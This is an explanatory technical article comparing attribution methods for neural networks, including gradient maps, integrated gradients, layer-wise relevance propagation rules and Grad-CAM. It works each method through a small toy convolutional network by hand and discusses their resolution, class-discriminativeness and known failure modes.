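# Relevance maps and class activation maps: fine detail, coarse regions and how to choose between them

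## What an attribution map shows and what sets its resolution

An attribution map assigns a number to each part of a neural network's input, or of one of its layers, to show how much that part contributed to a chosen output. The input may be a photograph, a stretch of an electrocardiogram, a DNA sequence or a paragraph of text. The numbers form a heatmap when drawn over the input in colour. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that "saliency map" and "interpretation map" are other names for much the same thing.

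People make attribution maps because a network can be right for a bad reason. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs where the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. The classifier had good accuracy, but it labelled huskies in snow as wolves, and the attribution map for such a picture highlighted the snow, not the animal. A blurry map is enough to catch that mistake, but not to show a biologist which of two neighbouring bases in a DNA sequence a prediction depended on. Much of the difficulty in choosing a method comes from this difference in how much detail is needed.

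Every map explains a single number. A classifier with ten classes produces ten numbers, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities that add up to one. The map usually explains a class's number before the softmax, called its score (or "logit"). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) both use this score. One reason to prefer it is that a class's probability can rise merely because another class's score fell. In the notation of *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), a network takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and produces a score S_c(x) for class c, and the map is a list of N numbers, R₁ to R_N, one for each input. Each class has its own map, so a photograph of a cat and a dog should have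 different maps for "cat" and "dog".

### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the vocabulary comes from convolutional networks. A convolution slides a filter, which is a short list of weights, along the input. At each stop it multiplies the inputs under the filter by the weights and adds the products. The list of results is a feature map, and each entry in it is a cell. The stride is the number of input positions the filter moves between stops. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the convolution and replaces negative numbers with zero. On images the filter slides in two directions, but the rest is the same.

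A small example network takes eight numbers as input, (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1), and applies two filters of width 2 and stride 2. Filter A has weights (1, 1), so it adds each pair. Filter B has weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second member of each pair from the first. A ReLU follows each filter, and neither filter has a bias (a constant added to the sum). The feature maps are A = (4, 0, 0, 4) and B = (2, 0, 0, 2). The output layer weights the four cells of A by (1, 1, 0, 0) and the four cells of B by (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), then adds the results to give a score of 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

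The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each measures how fast the score changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute them all in one pass from the output back to the input. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where its cell was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Here the first input reaches the score through A with weight 1 and through B with weight 0.5, so its derivative is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The second input adds to A but subtracts from B, so its derivative is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

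| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cell it feeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the gradient row mean different things. At positions 3 and 4, the ReLUs receive an input of exactly zero, where software sets the derivative to zero by convention. Raising the third input from 0 to 1 still activates cell 2 and increases the score by 1.5. At positions 5 to 8, no change of any size affects the score, because the output layer gives those cells zero weight.

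The last pair of inputs, at positions 7 and 8, is identical to the first pair, and both filters respond to it just as strongly, but it has no influence on the score. A map of this score that assigns any relevance to those positions is therefore wrong about the network, even if it looks sensible to someone who sees the same pattern in both places.

### Which part of the network the map explains

Two families of method produce most of the maps in use. Backpropagation-based methods start from the score and carry some quantity backwards to the individual inputs. The quantity may be the gradient or, in layer-wise relevance propagation, the score itself, which the method divides up again at each layer. Class activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, stop earlier: they weight the feature maps of one deep layer, add them together and get one number per cell. (One can also cover up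 parts of the input and record how the score changes. That is the most direct approach, but Ancona and colleagues point out that it can take hours for a single image.)

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, have a neat way of putting the two families in one frame. They cut the network in two:

f_full = f_explain ∘ f_pre

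They treat the early part, f_pre, as preprocessing. The attribution method explains only f_explain, and the "inputs" it scores are the outputs of f_pre. For most gradient-based methods, f_pre does nothing, so the map explains the whole network. In the standard use of Grad-CAM, f_pre contains every convolutional layer, so the map explains only what comes after them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) likewise describes Grad-CAM as a way of interpreting a convolutional network's classification module.

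In the toy network, f_pre is the two filters with their ReLUs and f_explain is the final weighted sum. If we attribute the score to the cells by multiplying each value by its weight, cell 1 gets 4 from A and 1 from B, and the other three cells get nothing, so the cell map is (5, 0, 0, 0). This map fully accounts for f_explain and correctly leaves out the last pair. It doesn't show that nine tenths of the 5 came from the first input and one tenth from the second, because that division happened inside f_pre.

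Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the last convolutional layer offers the best compromise between meaning and position, because deeper layers capture higher-level visual content but the fully connected layers that often follow the convolutions discard position. Their experiments fit this argument, at least in that Grad-CAM maps became much less class-discriminative at shallower layers. Rao and colleagues add that explaining the last few layers is much easier than explaining all of them. A class activation map can therefore look cleaner than a relevance map simply because it explains fewer layers, and only a comparison at equal depth can show how often that is the reason.

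### Few cells, and cells that mix their input

A map over a deep layer is coarse for two separate reasons, and people tend to run them together.

The most obvious limit on a class activation map's resolution is its small number of cells. VGG, an image classifier that much of this literature uses as its test case, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but its last convolutional layer has only 14 by 14 cells, so neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. To lay the map over the image, software upsamples it, stretching it to full size and filling the gaps by interpolation. This turns 196 numbers into 50,176 pixel values without adding any information from the network. The interpolation also produces the smooth edges of the blobs in published heatmaps.

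The other reason is that each cell may depend on far more than its own 16 pixels. The stretch of input that can influence a cell is its receptive field. For a plain chain of L layers, where layer l has filters of width k_l and stride s_l, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_{l−1})

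Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides. The toy network has a single layer with filter width 2 and stride 2, so r = 2 and its cells cover the input without overlapping. In real networks, the fields overlap heavily. For the 16-layer version of VGG, the formula gives a field of 212 pixels after the last pooling layer (a layer that merges neighbouring cells). Just before that pooling layer, the 14 by 14 layer has a field of 196 pixels, so its cells sit 16 pixels apart but each can depend on seven eighths of the picture's width. In ResNet-50, a later and deeper classifier, the field is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Araujo and colleagues note that in the most recent networks they list, a final cell usually has the entire image as its context.

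A bright cell in the top left corner of a class activation map can still indicate evidence in that corner, even though every cell can depend on nearly the whole input. This is partly because inputs inside a receptive field do not count equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. In a stack of four layers of filters of width 2 and stride 1, with all weights equal to one, a cell at the top depends on five inputs. One path leads up from each of the outermost inputs, four from each of the next ones in, and six from the middle one. With more layers, this pattern (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) approaches a Gaussian. The Gaussian's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in direct proportion to that number, so the inputs that matter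 most fill a shrinking fraction of the field.

Luo and colleagues also measured the effective field in trained networks by backpropagating a gradient of 1 from the central output cell. One network, which labelled street scenes pixel by pixel, had cells 16 pixels apart and a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after, which is much smaller than the theoretical field but still about nine times the cell spacing. Drawing a cell's value over the centre of its field is therefore defensible as a rough convention, but the 16-pixel grid makes the map look more exact than it is. The bell curve also describes average sensitivity, so the decisive evidence in a particular image can lie near the edge of a field.

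The two kinds of coarseness can occur separately, which matters a great deal for signals and sequences. The toy network has few cells and no mixing between them. The opposite case is a stack of ten "dilated" convolution layers, with width-3 filters at stride 1 and a spacing between the weights that doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512). By the same formula, every cell at the top has a receptive field of 2,047 samples. The map has one cell for every sample of the signal, so it needs no upsampling and its plot looks as fine as the signal itself, but each value may depend on about two thousand samples.

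### Three questions to bring to a map

Even with the layer settled, "how much did this part count?" is ambiguous. It can mean at least three things.

It can mean how much the score would change if this input changed slightly. The gradient measures this, and for the toy network it is 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call this sensitivity analysis and stress that it does not explain the score. For a network that detects cars, it shows what would make the image more or less of a car, when most people wanted to know what makes it a car. A common version squares the derivatives. In the toy network that gives 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to the squared length of the gradient, 2.5, and not to the score of 5.

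It can also mean asking how the score divides among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation to answer this question in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted pixel values that add up to the score, positive for evidence that the class is present and negative for evidence against it. Montavon and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks without biases, a very simple way to get such a sum is to multiply each input by its derivative. An input then counts if it is present and the network reacts to it. In the toy network, this gives 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.

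Measuring sensitivity and dividing the output among the inputs can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for only 100, so both rankings are correct. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a starker example, in which a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the entire output.

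Conservation guarantees only that the attributions add up to the score. Bach and colleagues note that many divisions satisfy it and that some of them are meaningless. In the toy network, one could assign all 5 units to the eighth input, which has no influence, and the sum would still be right. Whether a division is informative depends on the rule that produced it. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions that define it. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Error presumably explains some of that disagreement, but the methods must also be measuring different things.

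In the remaining meaning, the map shows where the evidence for a class lies. The exact shares hardly matter here, but the map has to mark the right region and be class-discriminative, i.e. the marked region has to move when one asks about another class. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a picture of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) gave finely detailed maps that were nearly identical for the two animals, while Grad-CAM's blurry maps marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". However, Grad-CAM could not show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular, because the stripes are finer than the cells of its map.

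Dividing relevance among the inputs can also help show where it lies, because the values can be summed over any region. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that summed relevance inside and outside an object's bounding box to measure how much a classifier relied on the surroundings. In the toy network, adding 4.5 and 0.5 gives the first cell's value of 5. Splitting that 5 into its parts again requires going back through the filters that f_pre set aside.

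## Making a relevance map for every input

A method has to pass values back through the filters to divide the first cell's 5 units between the two inputs beneath it. Several backpropagation-based methods, including the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), give the same map on the toy network, so the arithmetic is worth doing before comparing any pictures.

### Maps from the gradient

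The toy network's plain gradient map, R_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i, was (1.5, 0.5, 0, …), and its map from gradient times input, R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i, was (4.5, 0.5, 0, …). Gradient times input takes one backward pass, but it always assigns zero relevance to an input of zero, whatever the network does with that input. If black pixels have the value 0, the map can't mark them, even for a network that detects black.

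Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′). This solves the problem with the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the rise ends at x = 1 and the input is 2, the derivative averages ½ between 0 and 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at K points. Sarpong and Commey list a low K and the plain gradient among the choices that can make a map miss important features.

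With a baseline of zero, the averaging makes no difference for the toy network. A ReLU network without biases is linear along the line from zero to the input, so its gradient is constant there and the result is again gradient times input, (4.5, 0.5, 0, …). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by several of LRP's developers, proves this for all such networks and therefore argues against starting from exactly zero. Its experiments take five steps from each of five random points near zero.

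The choice of zero as the baseline doesn't come from the network, though. With a baseline of eight ones, which has a score of 4, the toy map becomes (3, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). These values add up to 1, the input's score minus the baseline's. The second input now gets 0 because it equals its baseline value, while the third and fourth get −1 each because they are lower than theirs. Both maps are correct, but they measure relevance against different baselines, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret either one.

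Guided backpropagation also follows the gradient, but at every ReLU it replaces negative values of the backward signal with zero. On the toy network this changes nothing, because both output weights in use are positive. Suppose filter B's output weights were −0.5. The score would be 3 and the gradient (0.5, 1.5, 0, …), but guided backpropagation would drop B's path and return (1, 1, 0, …). This is no longer the derivative of the score, and multiplying it by the input gives 4 rather than the score of 3.

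### Dividing the score with LRP

LRP runs the network forwards once, stores every activation, and then works backwards. The output neuron starts with the score as its relevance. Each neuron k then passes its relevance R_k down to the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The simplest rule, LRP-0, uses the actual contributions. If neuron j has activation a_j and a connection of weight w_jk to neuron k, then

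R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k, where z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk

In the toy network, the output neuron passes 4 units of relevance to the first cell of A and 1 unit to the first cell of B. The inputs 3 and 1 contributed 3 and 1 to the A cell, so they get 3 and 1 back. They contributed 3 and −1 to the B cell, a total of 2, so its 1 unit splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The first input receives a total of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the second 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

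The other common rules use the same scheme but measure contribution differently. In the table, w⁺ is the weight with negative values set to zero, and w⁻ is the weight with positive values set to zero. The last column shows each rule applied to the toy network's filters, after the output neuron passes down relevance values of 4 and 1.

| Rule | Share of R_k is proportional to | Usual place | Toy map (first two inputs) |
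|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | a_j w_jk | Dense layers near the output | 4.5, 0.5 |
| Epsilon, ε → 0 | a_j w_jk, with ε added to the total | Near the output | 4.5, 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) | Convolutional layers | 4.2, 0.8 |
| z-plus | a_j w⁺_jk | Convolutional layers | 4, 1 |
| Bounded input, 0 to 3 | x_j w_jk − l_j w⁺_jk − h_j w⁻_jk | First layer, on the raw input | 3.6, 1.4 |
| Flat | The same for every connected input | Lowest layer or layers | 2.5, 2.5 |

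Every row sums to 5, so all six maps satisfy conservation, yet the first input's share ranges from half to nine tenths.

The epsilon rule adds a small positive number to z_k, which absorbs some relevance when contributions are weak or partly cancel. With ε = 1 in the toy network's filter layer, the A cell passes on 4/5 of its relevance and the B cell, where the inputs partly cancel, passes on 2/3. As a result, 3.87 of the 5 units of relevance get through. Total relevance is therefore only approximately conserved for any ε above zero.

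The gamma rule counts positive contributions more heavily, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The z-plus rule is also the α = 1, β = 0 setting of the older alpha-beta rule, which multiplies positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the B cell's unit splits into 2 and −1. The A cell has no negative contributions, so the sums balance only if the software treats such cells as a special case. Montavon and colleagues report that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

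The bounded-input rule is for inputs that must lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h, as pixels do. It measures each input from its least favourable allowed value. Filter B subtracts the second input, so that input's least favourable value is 3. Its actual value is 1, so the rule gives it a positive contribution of 2, even though it lowered the cell's value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* relates the gamma rule to a Taylor expansion at each neuron around a nearby reference point, and the bounded-input rule can be read in the same way, with a reference point inside the allowed range. The flat rule divides a first-layer filter's relevance among its inputs without using evidence. A map that ends with this rule has one value per input, but its real resolution is that of the first layer's filters.

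### Why the epsilon rule is the gradient in disguise

In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a vanishing ε is the same as gradient times input. The proof has three steps.

We can write every neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k c_k. The output neuron's relevance is its own value, so its factor is 1.

Substituting this into the rule gives the relevance of a neuron one layer down, R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk (a_k / z_k) c_k. The fraction a_k / z_k is 1 for an active ReLU, where a_k = z_k, and 0 for an inactive one, where a_k = 0.

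That leaves c_j = Σ_k w_jk c_k, summed over the active neurons only. This is the same chain rule that backpropagation uses, so at the input c_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i and R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i.

This result still holds with biases as long as z_k includes them, but relevance is no longer conserved, because each bias acts as an extra input and takes a share. If filter A has a bias of 1, its cells become (5, 1, 1, 5) and the score becomes 7, but the map is still (4.5, 0.5, 0, …) and still sums to 5. One of the missing units stays with the bias in the first cell, and the other stays with the bias in the second cell, which is active although both its inputs are zero. Leaving the bias out of z_k would divide the first cell's 5 units between its inputs as 3.75 and 1.25, but the second cell would have no nonzero input to receive its unit.

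So LRP-0, the epsilon rule and gradient times input conserve the score exactly only when the network has no biases (and, for the epsilon rule, only in the limit as epsilon approaches zero). Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, with or without biases. In the network with the bias, the input scores 7 and a baseline of zeros scores 2, so the integrated gradients add up to 5.

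### Which rule goes where

No theorem determines which rule to use in which layer, and the recipes in use are partly based on what has worked. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and the bounded-input rule at the bottom. Binder, Weber and colleagues give a more detailed version for VGG-16 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They use LRP-0 in the dense layers, gamma in the convolutions, with γ varying exponentially between 1.0 and 0.01 across layers, and the bounded-input rule on the pixels. An older composite uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutions, and *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) also tests a version with the flat rule in the lowest layers.

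*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) reports that using LRP-0 throughout the network usually produces a noisy map, so people restrict it to the upper layers. The lower convolutions get a rule that favours positive contributions, because they are only a layer or two from the map a person sees and noise would show most there. The network compares classes in the dense layers, so a rule that drops negative contributions there discards much of what separates the classes.

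Some people still use z-plus in every hidden layer. Its appeal, according to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), is that it has no parameter to set and its maps are entirely positive.

### Why the maps look grainy

Relevance maps of photographs often look like scattered dots, with positive and negative values side by side. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* uses JPEG file size as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in. For VGG-16, the average map was about 5,800 bytes with integrated gradients, 1,800 with a mixture of LRP rules, and 700 with a method that covers patches 32 pixels wide.

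One cause is that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In a deep network, the gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical images. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. They point out that gradient times input has the same problem, while integrated gradients are somewhat less affected.

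Cancelling signs are another cause. If the toy network's first two inputs were 3 and 2.9, the B cell would be 0.1 and would add only 0.05 to the score, but the two inputs would still get relevances of 1.5 and −1.45 through it. Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 1.5 times its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −0.5 times to the other. A relevance of (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −0.5), then (2.5, −1.5), then (4.5, −3.5). The total stays at 1, but the difference between the two doubles at every layer.

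Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame division by z_k, which can be close to zero, but I think the cause is narrower.

In a ReLU network without biases, a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, so a tiny z_k comes with a tiny R_k and their ratio stays moderate. The ratio can become large when something breaks that proportionality. For example, a neuron with contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a bias of 1 has an activation of 1.1. If the rule leaves the bias out of the total, as Nyiri and Gibaru's formula for LRP-0 does, it divides by 0.1 instead of 1.1 and multiplies both contributions by eleven.

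Max pooling also adds grain to the map. A pooling window keeps only its largest value, so the whole gradient goes to that one position. If two neighbouring cells hold 2.0 and 1.9, the first gets all the gradient, and a slight change in the image can shift it all to the second. The VGG-16 recipe of Binder and colleagues instead divides relevance in proportion to the squared activations, which would give these two cells 53% and 47%.

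The dots can still mark pixels that the network is sensitive to. When *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* removed pixels in order of relevance, the order given by integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but then the decline stalled. One picture of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were removed, yet it looked almost intact, because those pixels didn't cover the pattern that a person would call the dog.

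### What the signs mean

In a gradient map, a negative value means that raising the input would lower the score. In gradient times input or LRP-0, it means that the input's present value lowered the score. The two signs can disagree for any signal that takes both positive and negative values, because a negative sample with a negative derivative has a positive product. With integrated gradients, the sign is relative to the baseline, which is why inputs of zero each got −1 in the toy example.

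A small value can also result from positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. The toy network's second input has a value of 0.5 because it gained 1 through filter A and lost 0.5 through filter B. The z-plus rule counts only the gain, so a map made with it can't show evidence against a class.

Whether part of an image counts as evidence against a class also depends on which number is being explained. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive. In the LRP map for the "passenger car" score, both vehicles contribute positively. In the map for the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of "passenger car", the locomotive contributes negatively because it raises the "locomotive" score more than the "passenger car" score.

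### When the map stops depending on the class

Rules that keep only positive contributions avoid the cancellation and give cleaner maps. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that these rules can make the map almost independent of the class it is supposed to explain.

Their argument treats each layer of the z-plus rule as a matrix of non-negative shares, and the map is the product of all the matrices, applied to the relevance at the output. Suppose there are again two neurons per layer, but each upper neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 0.4 to the other. A class that starts with (1, 0) goes to (0.6, 0.4), then to (0.52, 0.48), and reaches (0.5008, 0.4992) after four layers. A class that starts with (0, 1) ends at (0.4992, 0.5008), so the two maps are practically the same even though the starting points were as different as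 possible.

Sixt and colleagues' theorem generalises this. As more non-negative matrices are multiplied together, their product converges to a rank-one matrix, provided the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix sends every vector in the same direction, so the upper layers can change only the map's overall scale. Convolutions slow this convergence because each cell mixes only with its neighbours, and filters of width 1 don't mix positions at all.

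Real networks have a limited number of layers, so it takes experiments to find out how far this goes in practice. Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images each. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The z-plus rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1, and the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye.

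Sixt and colleagues also replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors and propagated them down through the network. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input), the vectors converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With the z-plus rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. DeepLIFT doesn't converge because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed that interaction, it converged too. Large α and β also prevented convergence in the alpha-beta rule, but the maps became rather noisy. The two small examples would lead one to expect this, because shares that shrink differences between neighbours remove the noise and the class information together.

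The composite recipes help only partly. On VGG-16, LRP-0 in the dense layers kept the class information as far as the last convolutional layer. Below that layer, where the recipe used alpha-beta, the dense layers could brighten or dim whole areas of the map but not change the detail inside them. This weakens the case for choosing a relevance map for its resolution, since the fine detail may be common to all classes and only the coarse shading specific to one. On ResNet-50, the composite didn't solve the problem even at the coarse level.

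Contrastive variants use subtraction to make the maps more class-discriminative. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, contrastive LRP makes one z-plus map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each to the same sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive values. Contrastive excitation backpropagation instead takes the difference, in the final dense layer, between the shares computed from the positive weights and those computed from the negative ones. Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying convergence remains. In the two-neuron example, subtraction leaves (0.0016, −0.0016), which has the right sign but is a very small difference between two large numbers, and scaling it up for display would hide that.

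Several of LRP's developers replied in the paper by Binder and colleagues, but they disputed something else, the use of randomisation tests to rank methods. These tests scramble a network's upper layers, and a method does well if its map changes. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on them. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map marked as most relevant, these same methods tracked the network's output better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. They also argued that if the early layers don't respond to an input, such as a patch of plain lake surface, the later layers can't make it relevant.

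That last point also applies to classes. Two classes share every layer but the last, which is a good reason to expect their maps to have the same blank areas. It doesn't explain why a cat map and a dog map should otherwise match, and it doesn't affect the theorem about matrix products.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that z-plus, guided backpropagation and similar rules filter out negative terms in a way that makes the map resemble the input. For a random network with one wide hidden layer and weights that favour no direction, they prove that the map approximately copies the input. This result covers guided backpropagation, which is not a product of non-negative matrices. To test Sixt and colleagues' account, they deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomising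 them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, but it seems weaker than they suggest, because matrices with so few entries left may have nearly orthogonal columns, a case the rank-one theorem excludes. On either account, a crisp outline of the animal is poor evidence that the map explains why the network chose that class.

### Two networks, one function

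Two networks can compute the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. A method has implementation invariance if it gives the same map for both. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes, but LRP in general does not have it.

We can see this in the toy network. Filter B computes x₁ − x₂ before its ReLU. An extra linear layer could instead compute u = x₁ + x₂ and v = 2x₂, and the filter could then take u − v, which equals x₁ − x₂ for every input. LRP-0 still gives (4.5, 0.5, 0, …). But with z-plus, the B cell's unit of relevance goes entirely to u, which passes 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, so the map changes from (4, 1, 0, …) to (3.75, 1.25, 0, …).

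This comes up in practice with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel and can be merged into the neighbouring convolution without changing the function the network computes. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried merging the two before running LRP, and when it kept them separate, it applied the same rule to the normalisation layer as to the convolutions. Other implementations pass relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged. These choices can give different maps for the same trained model, so a published LRP map needs a note of how the network was prepared as well as which rules were used.

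Some of this dependence is defensible, because a person who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may want a method that looks at its parts. But merging a normalisation layer doesn't change what the network computes, so it is hard to see why it should change the explanation. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, LRP needs a network that is, or has been converted to, a standard sequence of linear, ReLU and pooling layers. But it is fast. In the review's tests on VGG-16, it produced 204 maps per second, against 5.8 for integrated gradients.

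### Residual networks and relative LRP

ResNet departs from that standard sequence. Its blocks add their input, or a resized version of it, to the output of a few convolutions, so relevance that reaches the addition must be divided between the skip connection and the convolutions. Dividing it in proportion to their two values runs into the problem of cancelling signs again. If the skip connection supplies 3 and the convolutions −1, a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. For a given relevance, both parts grow in magnitude as the two values come closer to cancelling.

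*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance in proportion to absolute values instead. If h_s is the output of the skip connection and h_m is the output of the convolutions, the skip connection gets |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) of the relevance and the convolutions get the rest. In the example, the skip connection gets 1.5 and the convolutions get 0.5. Neither part can exceed the whole, and the two add up to it exactly. The drawback is that the convolutions get positive relevance even though they lowered the value. The method also uses z-plus in the other layers, so the convergence argument still applies.

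Otsuki and colleagues report better results than their baselines on tests that insert or delete pixels in order of relevance. Their raw maps concentrated too heavily on irrelevant regions, so they rounded the values to eight levels. The propagation conserves the score, but the values in the rounded map generally won't add up to it.

Nyiri and Gibaru propose relative LRP, which removes the division by the total z_k. Each input to a neuron gets its weight times its activation times the neuron's relevance, divided by the number of inputs. Small totals therefore can't make the relevance explode, and there is no parameter to tune. Residual blocks still need a division to bring their two branches to a common scale. They describe the result as conserving the score up to a factor.

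But the factor differs between neurons. Without the division, a neuron's activation is counted twice, once when the neuron receives relevance and again when it passes relevance on, so strongly active neurons count for more. In the toy network, the A cell's influence relative to the B cell's is 8 to 1, up from 4 to 1 under LRP-0. The ratio between the two inputs is 5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under LRP-0, and rescaling the map to sum to 5 doesn't bring it back to 9 to 1.

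Nyiri and Gibaru tested their method on a VGG-16 retrained to tell cats from dogs, keeping the 15% most relevant inputs of each image and setting the rest to zero. The network still classified 81% of the images correctly, compared with 62% when the best of the other LRP rules selected the inputs. On ResNet-50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was too large to be useful. But they applied each competing rule to every layer, which is how LRP tends to perform worst. A comparison with the usual practice of using different rules for different layers would be more informative.

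## Making a class activation map

LRP needs a rule for every layer and, in a residual network, a way to split relevance at every addition. A class activation map avoids these choices by stopping at one deep layer. The usual method, Grad-CAM, has no baseline and no parameters to set, and it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. But several of its steps discard information, and one can assign attribution to inputs the network never used.

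### The procedure

To make a Grad-CAM map for a class c:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, run the input through the network and store that layer's feature maps. Call the value of channel k at cell p f_k(p), and the number of cells Z.
2. Backpropagate from the score S_c to that layer. This gives a derivative for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over the cells of each feature map, to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂S_c/∂f_k(p).
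4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Apply a ReLU: M(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k f_k(p)).
6. Upsample the map to the size of the input and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In the toy network, only the output layer lies above the cells, so the derivatives are the output weights, which are (1, 1, 0, 0) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for B. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The map is 0.5 × (4, 0, 0, 4) + 0.25 × (2, 0, 0, 2) = (2.5, 0, 0, 2.5).

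Half of the attribution therefore falls on the last pair of inputs, which doesn't affect the score. The output layer gives weight only to the first two cells, but the averaging in step 3 spreads that weight over all four. The map's total of 5 matches the score only by coincidence. If we double the last pair to (6, 2), the score is still 5 but the map becomes (2.5, 0, 0, 5), so its brightest cell lies over inputs that don't affect the score.

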